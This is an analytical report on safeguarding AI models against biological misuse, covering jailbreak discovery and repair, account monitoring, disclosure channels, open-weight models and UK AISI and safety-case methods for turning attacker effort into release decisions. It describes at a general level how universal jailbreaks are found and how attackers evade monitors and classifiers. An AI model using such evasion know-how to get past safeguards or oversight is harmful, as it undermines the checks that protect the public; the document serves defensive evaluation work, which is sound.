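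The US research organisation RAND (2026) published a detailed strategy along these lines in August. Steph Guerra, the strategy's lead author, said in an interview RAND released in October that people can tamper with closed models too, and that planners must always assume there is a way round any single measure. She still includes model safeguards in the first of her four lines of defence.

Part of the appeal of this approach is that several imperfect controls can together stop most misusers. Suppose a misuser must get past three controls, each of which stops 80 per cent of the people who reach it. None of the three would look impressive in a demanding test. But if they fail independently, only 0.8 per cent of misusers (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) get past all of them. If the same skilled or well-funded people beat every control, up to 20 per cent get through, and the second and third controls add nothing.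 The case for this approach therefore depends on whether the controls fail for different reasons.

### Watching accounts

Monitoring can take in everything an account has done, so an attacker's persistence can make detection more likely. If each exchange has a probability d of drawing a reviewer's attention, the chance that at least one of n exchanges does so is 1 − (1 − d)^n, the same formula that earlier favoured the attacker. With d at 5 per cent, a project of 60 exchanges has about a 95 per cent chance of being noticed. This assumes that the exchanges are independent, which is as doubtful here as it was in the earlier calculation, because a scientist whose cover story makes one exchange look harmless will probably look harmless in the others too.

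Anthropic says that in every case in its September 2026 report it disrupted the activity and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, and that it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. These cases are successes, but they also show how slow monitoring can be. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, the researcher working on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic expects a non-expert to need only dozens of queries, so an amateur could finish a project long before such slow monitoring led to a response. The comparison is a little unfair, because the classifiers had already confined this researcher to weaker models and the reviewers had less reason to hurry.

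A banned person can still open another account. The operator of the virologists' platform returned under new identities, even though Anthropic had also worked with partners to take down the relay networks that carried the traffic. In one of the report's cyber cases, criminals used a stolen access key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. Anyone monitoring that account would have initially assumed that its owner was an honest customer.

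The published cases can't show what share of misuse Anthropic catches, because the company can describe only what it found. A better test would be to plant attackers and measure what share of them the monitors identify, and how much help those attackers receive before they are identified. OpenAI's two-day exercise with red-team traffic measured the share identified, but the red-teamers made little effort to look like ordinary users.

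### Closing a jailbreak

Once a developer learns of a jailbreak, it can reproduce the attack, generate variants, and add them to its classifier's training data. It also adds harmless requests that resemble the attack, so that the retrained classifier doesn't block them, and checks the false positive rate before deploying the new version. Training on variants is meant to stop the whole family of attacks, because a classifier that recognises only the original wording will fail as soon as somebody rephrases it.

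How quickly developers can fix jailbreaks is disputed. Google has said that it takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. OpenAI fixed all seven universal attacks that the UK AI Security Institute found, which supports their view, but the institute had shared its findings and a hostile attacker would not. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also point out that the public can't see how fast developers respond. That is a serious gap in a case for safety that relies on fast response, so a later calculation of what response time is worth will have to use assumed figures.

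If a repair would take too long, a developer can withdraw a hosted model almost at once, though this cuts off every honest user. Claude Fable 5 was withdrawn soon after its launch over fears that attackers could get round its cyber safeguards. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, the US Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from the model, and the company took it offline worldwide. The department later lifted its restrictions. SecureBio criticises officials for improvising, and expects improvisation to be far more dangerous in biology, where risks are harder to observe and measure.

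### Reporting a jailbreak

Many people who find jailbreaks don't work for the company that developed the model. Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, argue that these people often have nowhere safe to report what they find. Posting a powerful biological jailbreak in public would give it to misusers before the developer could act, and they found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report one privately.

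At some companies, the route for reporting biological and chemical jailbreaks is a bounty programme. The finder must apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the company then grades the report by criteria it doesn't publish. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. Google directs people to the feedback buttons in its products, which give them no way to describe a method and no promise of a reply. SpaceXAI gives an email address. Barton-Cooper used it in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response. This is one person's experience, but he had followed the company's instructions.

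Even where a reporting channel exists, the agreements can limit what participants share. Anthropic's terms forbid them to discuss jailbreaks outside the programme without its consent, including those it has already fixed. It is unclear whether a participant who finds that a jailbreak works on several companies' models may warn the other companies. Forbidding such warnings would be hard to defend on safety grounds, because a flaw that one company has fixed could remain unfixed in another's model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits also discourages disclosure, since a written record of a known flaw could help a plaintiff, but they offer no direct evidence that this explains any company's silence.

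They don't want people who find working attacks to publish them. They would keep prompts and harmful answers confidential, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and inform governments and other affected developers at any time. They also ask for public grading criteria, an appeal to an independent expert and channels that stay open all year. OpenAI had opened a year-round channel for biology in July, when it made its bounty permanent, but the programme remained private.

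In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would collect reports, grade them by one standard, notify all affected developers at once, and publish how often jailbreaks occur and how long each company takes to fix them. Software security has had such a body, the CERT Coordination Center, since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models into the center's process. Anthropic already runs a more open channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It requires no non-disclosure agreement and lets finders tell other companies, but it pays nothing and doesn't cover biology.

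The proposal would make this position easier to assess, because outsiders could see how long developers take to fix jailbreaks. Its main risk is theft. A store of working biological jailbreaks would be a tempting target, and some might still work on models whose developers had been slow to fix them. The clearinghouse would therefore need to hold as little as possible for as short a time as possible, which conflicts somewhat with its other purpose of keeping shared data for training classifiers.

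### Checking the user and the DNA order

Trusted access also helps monitoring, because reviewers know who the users are and what work to expect of them. Guerra compares it to existing arrangements that let scientists use human genome data without making the data public. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that she would also limit access to the biological datasets most open to misuse, using tiers, so that only legitimate scientists could use them. According to the same article, Anthropic doesn't offer protein design and other research biology functions for general use in its most capable model. Each company currently sets its own restrictions. SecureBio wants a national standard under which unverified users would not get advanced biological capabilities by default.

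Gene-synthesis screening comes later, when someone tries to turn information into material. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins, and check that the customer has a legitimate reason for ordering it. The great advantage of screening is that it applies equally whether the customer got the design from a jailbroken chatbot, a textbook or a downloaded model.

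Screening also has gaps. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the US policy institute CSIS, warns that fixed lists can't keep up if people can design novel organisms fairly easily. CSIS thinks this capability is considerably beyond today's AI systems but may be closer than it seems, and it describes work on wider screening as at an early stage. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions*, a 2026 paper, goes beyond the sequence itself. Its priorities include checking metadata and audit logs before synthesis and better enforcement of existing protections for materials and equipment.

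AI may also weaken DNA screening directly. SecureBio lists evading it among the tasks at which frontier models are improving, and the early GPT-6.2 Astra described above rarely refused such requests without its classifiers. A single jailbreak could therefore weaken both the model's safeguards and DNA screening, so multiplying their failure rates as if they were independent would make the combination look safer than it is.

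### RAND's four lines of defence

Guerra groups the nine measures in RAND's strategy into four lines of defence, which extend from the first idea for an attack to its aftermath.

| Line of defence | Number of measures | What they do | Whom they mainly affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to information | 3 | Strengthen safeguards, including those for open models, and limit sensitive AI systems to approved users | People with little money or expertise |
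| Access to materials | 1 | Extends the screening of products and customers | People with little money or expertise |
| Detection of misuse | 2 | Monitor the use of AI models in real time and share warning signs | Those with the resources to get round access limits |
| Response and attribution | 3 | Provide early warning, a fast response to outbreaks and identification of the attacker | States and well-funded groups |

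The last column is the most useful for choosing a simulated attacker. Guerra thinks model safeguards might stop a lone actor but would not, by themselves, slow a sophisticated state programme. A state may still hold back if it expects other countries to identify it and contain the outbreak before the attack achieves much. A workshop summary from CGSR (2026), a security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, similarly calls for deterrence designed around particular actors and types of attack. It adds that governments will have to accept some insecurity and manage the risks, since they can't eliminate them. Deterrence is much less effective against someone who doesn't care about being caught.

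No AI company can build the detection part of the strategy alone. As summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, activity spread across several AI models, DNA suppliers and equipment sellers may look ambiguous to each company but form a clear warning when their records are combined. That requires shared infrastructure and, presumably, rules about when a company may pass on information about a customer. Existing practice falls well short. OpenAI told no authority about the users it banned for asking about biological weapons, so a DNA supplier would have had no reason to scrutinise an order from any of them.

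The strategy concentrates on catastrophes. The host of RAND's podcast *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) describes its subject as events at least ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic. Detecting outbreaks and producing treatments quickly make sense as defences at that scale, because a disease that spreads for months leaves time to limit the damage. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026) calls for the United States to invest in AI-enabled disease surveillance and diagnostics. Response would be much less useful against a smaller attack that does all its harm in a few days, so prevention would matter more.

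RAND acknowledges that some of the measures it proposes will take years to build and that several lose effectiveness if the United States acts alone. A company deciding whether to release a model this month can therefore count only on the measures that already work. If it cites DNA screening as a reason to accept a weaker classifier, it should be able to say what share of the DNA synthesis market screens orders.

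### After the first success

An adaptive attacker can study monitoring like any other safeguard. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, found that misuse spread over many harmless-looking requests is hard to detect, although defences that track a user's requests over time showed promise. Anthropic's cyber cases suggest how fast attackers could adapt. A group that the company links to Russian espionage had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malware, and rebuild the malware until they no longer did. Nobody has reported the same method in biology, but attackers could evade fixed detection rules there in a similar way.

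So a developer that relies on monitoring still has to decide which attacker to assume. It has to test its monitors against people who know roughly how the monitors work and are trying to look like ordinary customers. Looking like an ordinary customer is a different skill from getting a forbidden answer out of a model, and the prize contests described earlier did little to test it.

The other difficulty is that response begins only after something has gone wrong. In ordinary software security, an intruder often has to stay inside a system to profit, so removing them ends much of the harm. Someone who is banned from a model keeps what they have already learned from it. Closing a jailbreak after two days removes most of its value to someone who needs months of help, but it comes far too late to stop the more worrying misuser, an expert who lacked only one piece of information and got it in a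 single session.

Controls on materials don't share this weakness, since they act after a person has the information but before there is a weapon. They are the best answer to the objection that relying on outside controls means accepting too easily that an attacker will get past the model's safeguards once.

### If a comparable model can be downloaded

Monitoring, bans, repairs and withdrawal all require the developer to run the model, but users can run an open-weight model wherever they choose. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, notes that the developer of a closed model can see who is using it and for what, and can update, restrict or withdraw it, whereas nobody can recall an open-weight model after release.

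This leads to an objection to every kind of strict testing, which is strongest when put in terms of uplift. Let p₁ be a misuser's chance of success with a jailbroken closed model, and q the chance with the best open model after someone has removed its safeguards. Even if the closed model's safeguards were perfect, the misuser could still use the open one, so those safeguards can reduce the chance of success by at most p₁ − q. Take the invented amateur from earlier, whose chance is 0.1 per cent without a model and 0.5 per cent with the jailbroken closed model. If an open model would raise it to 0.4 per cent, perfect protection of the closed model lowers the amateur's chance by only 0.1 percentage points, a quarter of the gain. The developer still has to do all the stricter testing, and its honest users get more refusals, for this small reduction.

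RAND's research on open-weight models supports both premises. Guerra says her team evaluated a few of them and found their capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. She says removing the safeguards was easy and cheap, and she thinks many capable actors could do it. She didn't name the models or give the cost in the interview, so we can't tell from her account how similar the models are in biology. She also cautions that getting information from a model is one small step in the long process of carrying out an attack.

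Other evidence on the second premise is broader. University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that a team led by the university and FAR.AI tested 21 popular open-weight models and modified all of them to bypass their safeguards. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, a search for versions with their refusals removed returns more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face, the main public library of open-weight models. Even without modification, every open-weight model in SecureBio's BioTIER test refused fewer than half of the dangerous requests, so many users wouldn't need a modified version.

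Developers of open models also seldom test for the risks specific to those models. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of their evaluation criteria, and most met none.

Restricting open models would remove the reason for the objection, but governments may not want to. In a July letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, acknowledged the risks of open-weight models but urged policymakers not to ban them, arguing that they let more people find and fix weaknesses. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied a few days later that open weights were at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop. Each side has a commercial interest in its position. Guerra herself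 calls open models a central part of the AI ecosystem and would prefer safeguards that survive tampering, though she is unsure anyone will manage to build them.

### How far ahead the closed model is

The objection fails when the closed model is well ahead of the open one. If the open model in the example raised the amateur's chance only to 0.15 per cent, a perfect safeguard on the closed one would prevent almost nine tenths of the gain. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how far closed models lead open ones in biology, and there seems to be no published measurement of that gap, either in months or in scores.

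The indirect evidence is mixed. Anthropic's August 2026 statement about Fable 5's "significant uplift" implies a real lead over open models at that time, given how the company defined the term. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi K3, concedes that its model trails the best from Anthropic and OpenAI, although it claims better results on some software tasks. Neither company is a neutral judge, and neither says how large the lead is. Guerra's word "comparable" suggests a smaller one.

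The gap between open and closed models is hard to measure. SecureBio combines several biosecurity benchmarks into one Bio Capabilities Index, and some newer models score below their predecessors because their safeguards make them refuse questions. Counting those refusals as ignorance would make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. Safety tests can err in the other direction because their tasks are often too easy. Brown and colleagues found that internet searches and unguarded open models were enough for most of the tasks in existing tests, so a closed model can fail such a test without giving an attacker anything new. They wrote harder biology questions that two open models usually got wrong. But two of the three strong models used to check the answers, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, also had open weights, so the questions can't show that closed models were ahead.

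Safeguards on a closed model are worth having even if its lead over open models is temporary. If open models reach the same level a year later, the safeguards will have given defenders a year to extend DNA screening and build the slower parts of RAND's strategy. The argument from available alternatives is also too convenient for the companies that might use it. Two developers of closed models could each cite the other's weak safeguards as a reason not to improve their own. Each would be right that an alternative exists, but together they would be creating the danger.

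Monitoring can sometimes cover downloadable models too. The largest ones need expensive hardware, and the Combating Terrorism Center notes that cloud providers often run open models for customers. These providers could monitor accounts much as OpenAI does, though a misuser with enough computing power could avoid this by running the model privately.

The open-weight objection therefore weakens the case for monitoring and rapid response more than the case for controls outside the model. A misuser who switches to a downloaded model escapes the developer's monitoring but still has to obtain materials, and a supplier that screens its orders can refuse an order regardless of which model produced the design.

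## How measured attacker effort becomes a release decision

Suppose that expert testers find a universal biological jailbreak after 30 hours of work. Supporters of the four positions could all accept that figure and still disagree about what the developer should do next. Those who want a defence to survive a determined, adaptive attacker would probably hold the model back until its safeguards lasted much longer. Those who match the test to the likely misuser would first ask whether anyone who stood to gain from the model would spend 30 hours trying to break it. Supporters of fixed tests could allow the release because no known attack had worked. Those who rely on monitoring would also release the model and focus on detecting the next jailbreak quickly.

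None of them can justify their answer without a way to estimate risk from hours of attacker effort. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which found the seven universal attacks on ChatGPT agent, has published a process for this, a worked argument that follows it, and some measurements of its own.

### Five steps from a requirement to a decision

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* divides the evaluation of misuse safeguards into five steps. The steps do not cover safeguards against the theft of a model's weights.

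The developer begins by stating what its safeguards must achieve. Usage policies usually forbid certain uses of the model, such as malicious cyberattacks. The institute recommends turning each ban into a requirement that the safeguards prevent that use. This is a much stronger commitment, because successful misuse then shows that the developer failed, not just that a customer broke the rules. The institute also sees value in naming the threat actors and stating any assumptions. In biology, a developer might require its safeguards to stop an amateur with a public jailbreak and a few weeks to spare from getting sustained help with a known weapon.

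Next, the developer lists the safeguards it plans to use. System safeguards, such as refusals and classifiers, act on people who already have access. Access safeguards keep threat actors from getting access, and maintenance safeguards keep the other defences working over time. Fixing jailbreaks quickly is a maintenance safeguard, so a developer that relies on it has to include it in the plan and produce evidence that it works.

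The third step is to gather that evidence. The institute accepts red-teaming of the whole system or its parts, static tests on existing data, and automated attacks. It wants outside organisations to gather some of the evidence or check the developer's. The fourth step is to plan regular retesting, because new jailbreaks can weaken a defence that was adequate at launch. Finally, the developer combines the evidence and the plan into a written justification that the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to. The institute sees value in showing this justification to outside reviewers and possibly publishing a redacted version.

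These steps don't specify how strong an attacker to assume or what result counts as a pass, so a developer that sets a modest requirement at the start can satisfy it with modest evidence. But the developer has to put its choice in writing, where a reviewer can object to it. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* addresses this gap by covering how to measure a safeguard's effectiveness and what threshold to set for a given level of risk.

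### The example safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary developer whose model could meaningfully help misusers if it had no safeguards. The developer wants to show that, with safeguards, the model adds no more than a threshold amount, T, of expected large-scale harm, which could be measured in deaths per year or financial damage.

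The safety case assumes a novice attacker with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. Someone counts as having made an attempt only after spending more than two weeks on it. The developer hires testers for their skill at evading safeguards, tells them at least as much about the defences as a novice could learn, and pays them large sums for success. They hold no shares in the company, because shares might give them a reason to fail. The safety case matches its assumed attacker to the people expected to misuse the model, but deliberately uses more capable people to test the safeguards, so any error is likely to overestimate the risk.

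Specialists write a set of harmful requests that represents the whole route to a weapon. Each tester tries to get the requests answered, in any order, and graders score every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). Each tester's results are then plotted as a curve showing the number of requests answered against the time spent on evasion. The curve would stay flat for a while and then rise steeply if the tester found a universal jailbreak, but would climb slowly throughout if each request needed a new trick.

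Account bans need to be measured separately, because testers who keep losing their accounts spend little time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer tells testers when it would have banned them but lets them continue, and adds time to their score for each ban. Another team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account. Specialists then adjust that time for illegal methods that the testers can't use. Bans could easily matter more than the classifier. With invented figures, ten bans at four hours each would add 40 hours to a jailbreak that took seven hours to find.

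### From hours to expected harm

Clymer and colleagues then feed the curves into what they call an uplift model, which estimates how much harm the AI model adds:

added risk = a × D × the average of [p₁(t) − p₀(t)]

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage a successful attempt would do, and t is the time a novice is willing to invest. The average is over the values of t among novices. The chance of success within time t is p₁ with the guarded model and p₀ with no model.

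Specialists have to estimate a, D, p₀ and how novices' patience varies. Tests of the unguarded model show how far it could raise the chance of success. In one such result from UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol, compared with a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The institute also reports that novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies, and that heavier users were more likely to succeed. It gives no figures for these laboratory findings, so it is hard to know how much weight to put on them. Hong and colleagues found no such benefit from heavier use on the one task where they could check.

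In the uplift model, safeguards reduce risk by causing delay. Suppose that a novice with an unguarded model would make Q requests a day. A project of r requests then takes r/Q days. With safeguards it takes r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time spent evading them. The novice ends up with the same chance of success, but later:

p₁(r/Q + E(r)) = p(r/Q), where p is the chance of success with the unguarded model

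Suppose, again with invented figures, that a project requires 60 requests and a novice makes two a day. The project takes 30 days with an unguarded model, and evading safeguards adds 20 more, for a total of 50. A novice willing to spend 40 days would finish with the unguarded model but give up partway through with the safeguarded one.

The developer does not release the model if the estimated risk is above T. After release, it keeps testing, giving its testers months to search for jailbreaks, including on social media and black markets, as misusers would. If a new estimate suggests that the risk will exceed T, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

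Clymer and colleagues admit that the month is arbitrary, but they check whether it is short enough. In a simulation with example figures, a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. The risk takes three months to pass the threshold because the simulated novices need a long time to complete their projects. A developer that acted within a month would have two months to spare.

That margin depends on doubtful assumptions. The uplift model assumes that novices make a fixed number of requests a day and gain nothing from making more. But someone who used a public jailbreak to collect every answer in a weekend could keep working after the jailbreak was fixed. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt a weapon, although a well-publicised one might attract people who would not otherwise have tried.

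The safety case faces a more serious difficulty with the newest models, because it must show that helping novices is the only way the model could push risk above the threshold. Anthropic could not claim this for Mythos 5 without safeguards, because it had judged that the model could significantly help well-resourced actors. It would need a second argument for skilled teams, with a different curve and probably a much shorter response time. Clymer and colleagues leave fast-developing harms as an open problem. They also describe their uplift model as a toy with highly uncertain inputs, and warn that choosing cautious values throughout could cause false alarms that burden companies for no benefit.

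### What UK AISI's testers found

The institute's best-known measurement compares two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. On the earlier system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply an attack that was already public. The later system required a new universal jailbreak, which took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. Both attacks concerned biological misuse and got the systems to produce most of what their safeguards should have blocked.

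One pair of systems can't establish a trend, and other comparisons show how much the choice of pair matters. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Xander Davies about the institute's work, gives rough times for two more. The table shows how long expert testers needed to find a universal jailbreak.

| What differs | Weaker case | Stronger case | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date: two systems six months apart, tested on biology | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | About 40 |
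| Provider: latest models from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours | About 10 |
| Domain: one model, tested outside biology and on biology | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours | About 30 |

The last row helps explain why public impressions of jailbreaking differ so much. Someone can post an offensive answer from a new model within minutes of its release, even if the developer is right that its biological safeguards are strong. For the same reason, a developer can't use a good result in biology to justify releasing a model that is dangerous in another domain.

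The institute attributes the progress to companies' investment in defences, not to more capable models. In data from a public attack contest, models' scores on a standard science test explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in their robustness (R² = 0.097). A more capable model may even be easier to attack if it understands a language or an encoding that a weaker monitoring system doesn't. A developer can't assume that a new model will be at least as hard to jailbreak as the last one, so it needs to measure the effort again.

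UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but the hours needed to find one show whether a system fails to a published trick or takes an expert a working day to break. Davies calls time a rough metric and expects attacks to become more sophisticated wherever dedicated adversaries keep trying. He thinks developers are a long way from solving the problem.

These times need adjusting before anyone uses them in a risk estimate. They come from experts, and the institute expects a novice to take far longer to develop an attack like the seven-hour one. They also cover only models released up to October 2025. A tester found the one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's later production classifier after 30 hours, so the best current defences probably take longer to break than the institute's figures suggest.

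The institute calls the time that safeguards provide for other protections an "adaptation buffer". It cites outside data indicating that open models are four to eight months behind closed ones. That figure is not specific to biology, but it suggests that a safeguard that holds for a year may outlast the protected model's lead over open models.

### A worked example with invented figures

The following calculation is much simpler than the safety case's and uses invented inputs, but it shows how attacker effort and response time combine. Suppose that 200 people a year want to use a model to make a biological weapon. All of them would try for 10 minutes to get past its safeguards, 20 per cent would persist for 7 hours, and 2 per cent would persist for 70. Suppose also that anyone who persists long enough finds a jailbreak. If a jailbreak takes 10 minutes to find, all 200 people get past the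 safeguards in a year. If it takes 7 hours, 40 do, and if it takes 70 hours, 4 do.

Suppose somebody publishes a working jailbreak once a year and the developer takes 14 days to close it. If the 200 would-be misusers start at an even rate through the year, about 8 (200 × 14/365) start during those 14 days. All 8 get through, however much effort the original discovery took. With the 70-hour defence, almost all of them would have failed without the leak. With the 7-hour defence, one or two would have succeeded anyway, so the leak adds about 6. With the 10-minute defence, the leak adds nobody because everyone was already getting through.

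If s is the share of people who would persist long enough and d is the number of days the jailbreak stays public, the yearly total is

200 × [s + (1 − s) × d/365]

| Time needed to find a jailbreak | No public jailbreak | Public for 1 day | Public for 14 days | Public for 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 7 hours | 40 | 40 | 46 | 66 |
| 70 hours | 4 | 5 | 12 | 36 |

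A developer with a 7-hour defence and a 14-day response should work on the defence first. Raising it to 70 hours cuts the number of misusers who get through from 46 to 12, whereas responding in one day would cut it only to 40. Once the defence lasts 70 hours, response time matters more. A one-day response would then cut the 12 to 5, whereas a defence that no misuser could break alone would cut it only to 8, because some would still get through using the leak. More people get through using the leak than by breaking the defence themselves once the response time d exceeds 365 × s/(1 − s). This threshold is about 91 days for the 7-hour defence and little more than a week for the 70-hour one.

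Someone who gets past the safeguards is still unlikely to produce a weapon. The invented amateur from earlier has a 0.1 per cent chance of success alone and 0.5 per cent with the model's help, so each such person who gets through adds 0.004 expected successes. If a leak takes 14 days to close, the 7-hour defence allows about 0.18 additional successes a year and the 70-hour defence about 0.046. Suppose the developer's threshold is 0.05 a year, or one additional success in 20 years. It could then narrowly justify releasing the model with the 70-hour defence. If the leak took 60 days to close, that defence would allow 0.14 additional successes a year, which is above the threshold, and the developer could not release the model.

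The calculation's simplifications may overstate the risk in some ways and understate it in others. A harder defence would probably leak less often, because fewer people could find a jailbreak to publish. If one was published, people who had given up might return when they heard about it, which would make the leak worse than the table suggests. But two weeks may be too short for an amateur who needs months of help.

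### Where the inputs come from

Only an adaptive test can distinguish the 7-hour defence from the 70-hour one. Both block every known attack, so a fixed test would give them the same result, and FAR.AI's method would put the same lower bound on the effort needed to break each. A fixed test could show that the 10-minute defence is weak, because the attack that broke it in the institute's own case was already public. Only adaptive testers can measure how long a repaired defence lasts, because they have to look for attacks that still work.

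Testing a model can't show how many people would try to misuse it or how persistent they would be. Those figures have to come from intelligence work, banned accounts and recorded cases, and they affect the decision as much as the hours do. With 400 would-be misusers instead of 200, every total in the table doubles and the 70-hour defence with the 14-day leak fails the test. A developer that spent heavily on red-teaming but guessed the number and persistence of misusers would still have little idea of the result, even with a precise figure for the hours.

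A developer can estimate the response time from records of past repairs, or from a drill in which testers report a jailbreak without warning and someone times the repair. Such a drill measures only part of d because it leaves out the time the developer would take to notice the jailbreak. Drills take little effort compared with months of red-teaming, and the example suggests that a developer with strong classifiers would learn more from them than from another round of attacks.

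### Grading a jailbreak

A developer that keeps finding jailbreaks can't treat each one as an emergency. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes a scale for deciding which are serious. The company was drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in its cyber-defence programme. Two of the scale's four criteria describe what the attacker gains, and the other two describe how soon the jailbreak could become a real problem.

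| Criterion | A jailbreak scores high if | Fit with biology |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | It goes well beyond existing tools and could significantly speed up even experts | Good, but harder to measure |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many different offensive tasks | Partial |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works on the first or second try, with little skill | Poor as a measure of how close an attack is |
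| Discoverability | It is already widely known and available online | Good |

Capability gain is close to what biosecurity specialists call uplift. Anthropic used the idea to assess the report behind the June suspension of Fable 5. Amazon researchers had got the model to identify software flaws. According to Anthropic, several less capable models could find the same flaws, so the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. Anthropic was judging a report about its own product, but others can repeat the comparison by giving the same task to other models. In biology, nobody can safely test a model's answers, so specialists have to judge from the text how much they would help an attacker. The wording for a high score also needs changing, because a jailbreak that turned novices into competent amateurs could be very dangerous even if it saved experts no time.

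The scale measures breadth by the number of distinct offensive tasks a jailbreak works on. A misuser with one biological project needs a jailbreak that works at every difficult stage of that project, not one that works on twenty unrelated weapons. For an expert who lacks one piece of information, a jailbreak that answers only that question may be enough. A biological version of the scale would therefore have to count stages and specify who is attempting the project.

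Ease of weaponisation is the criterion that fits biological misuse least well. If a model writes working attack code, the attacker may have little left to do, so the effort of prompting is a reasonable measure of how close the attack is. But someone attempting biological misuse still has to obtain materials and do the laboratory work, even with a perfect set of answers. The criterion is still useful for judging who can use the jailbreak, because an amateur can paste in a prompt that works first time.

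Discoverability applies here almost unchanged, and it determines whether the leak in the worked example happens at all. A jailbreak posted on a public forum is available to everyone who starts before the repair, while one that needs specialist knowledge is available only to the few who would have found it themselves.

The planned response would also need to change. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity, and its example is a jailbreak already causing devastating harm to power grids or banks. In biology, the equivalent evidence would be an outbreak, and closing the jailbreak then could not help the people already infected. A biological scale would have to call for the fastest response based on what a jailbreak could provide, before anyone had used it. The Frontier Model Forum's later draft uses much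 the same four measures.

### What official texts require

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Under Measure 5.1 of its safety and security chapter, companies that sign the Code will use safety measures that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". Its examples of such pressure are fine-tuning attacks, which retrain a model to remove its refusals, and jailbreaking.

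How robust the safeguards must be depends on the company's own risk criteria. The company must define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, and justify how it uses them to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin that allows for people getting round the safeguards. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must not proceed, and may have to withhold, restrict or withdraw the model. This process is similar in structure to the safety case, with the developer choosing the value of T. Before release, the company must also tell the EU's AI Office the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. The publication of a universal jailbreak would be an obvious condition to list.

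Measure 5.1 lists kinds of attack but does not require a company to specify who it expects to jailbreak its model. Measure 6.1, which covers model theft, does require a company to specify which threat actors its security is meant to stop, including both insiders and non-state outsiders. The Code also exempts a company from the security commitment if its model is less capable than one that anyone can download. The commitment on safety measures has no such exemption, so the existence of a more capable open-weight model would not excuse weak defences against jailbreaks.

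Appendix 3.2 of the Code comes closer to describing a misuser. It requires elicitation that matches the capabilities of potential misuse actors, according to *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model during a test, for example with better prompts, extra tools or further training. The summary applies the matching principle to tests of what a model can do, so a company could imitate a skilled user in those tests and still test its safeguards against an unskilled one.

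The Code also requires the company to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model after release, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to one already assessed. The company normally can't hold back their findings for more than 30 business days, which is far more open than the bounty agreements described earlier. It may take longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk, as publishing a working biological jailbreak easily would.

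The American guidance is more specific about attackers and less binding. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a second public draft of voluntary guidelines, recommends that developers compare their red team's expertise, resources and time with those of a relevant threat actor. If the testers have less, the developer can compensate by giving them more access or an easier task. The testers should also know at least as much about the system as an attacker could. NIST also advises developers to consider whether a bypass could become public and how quickly they could fix it, which are the two conditions behind the 14-day leak.

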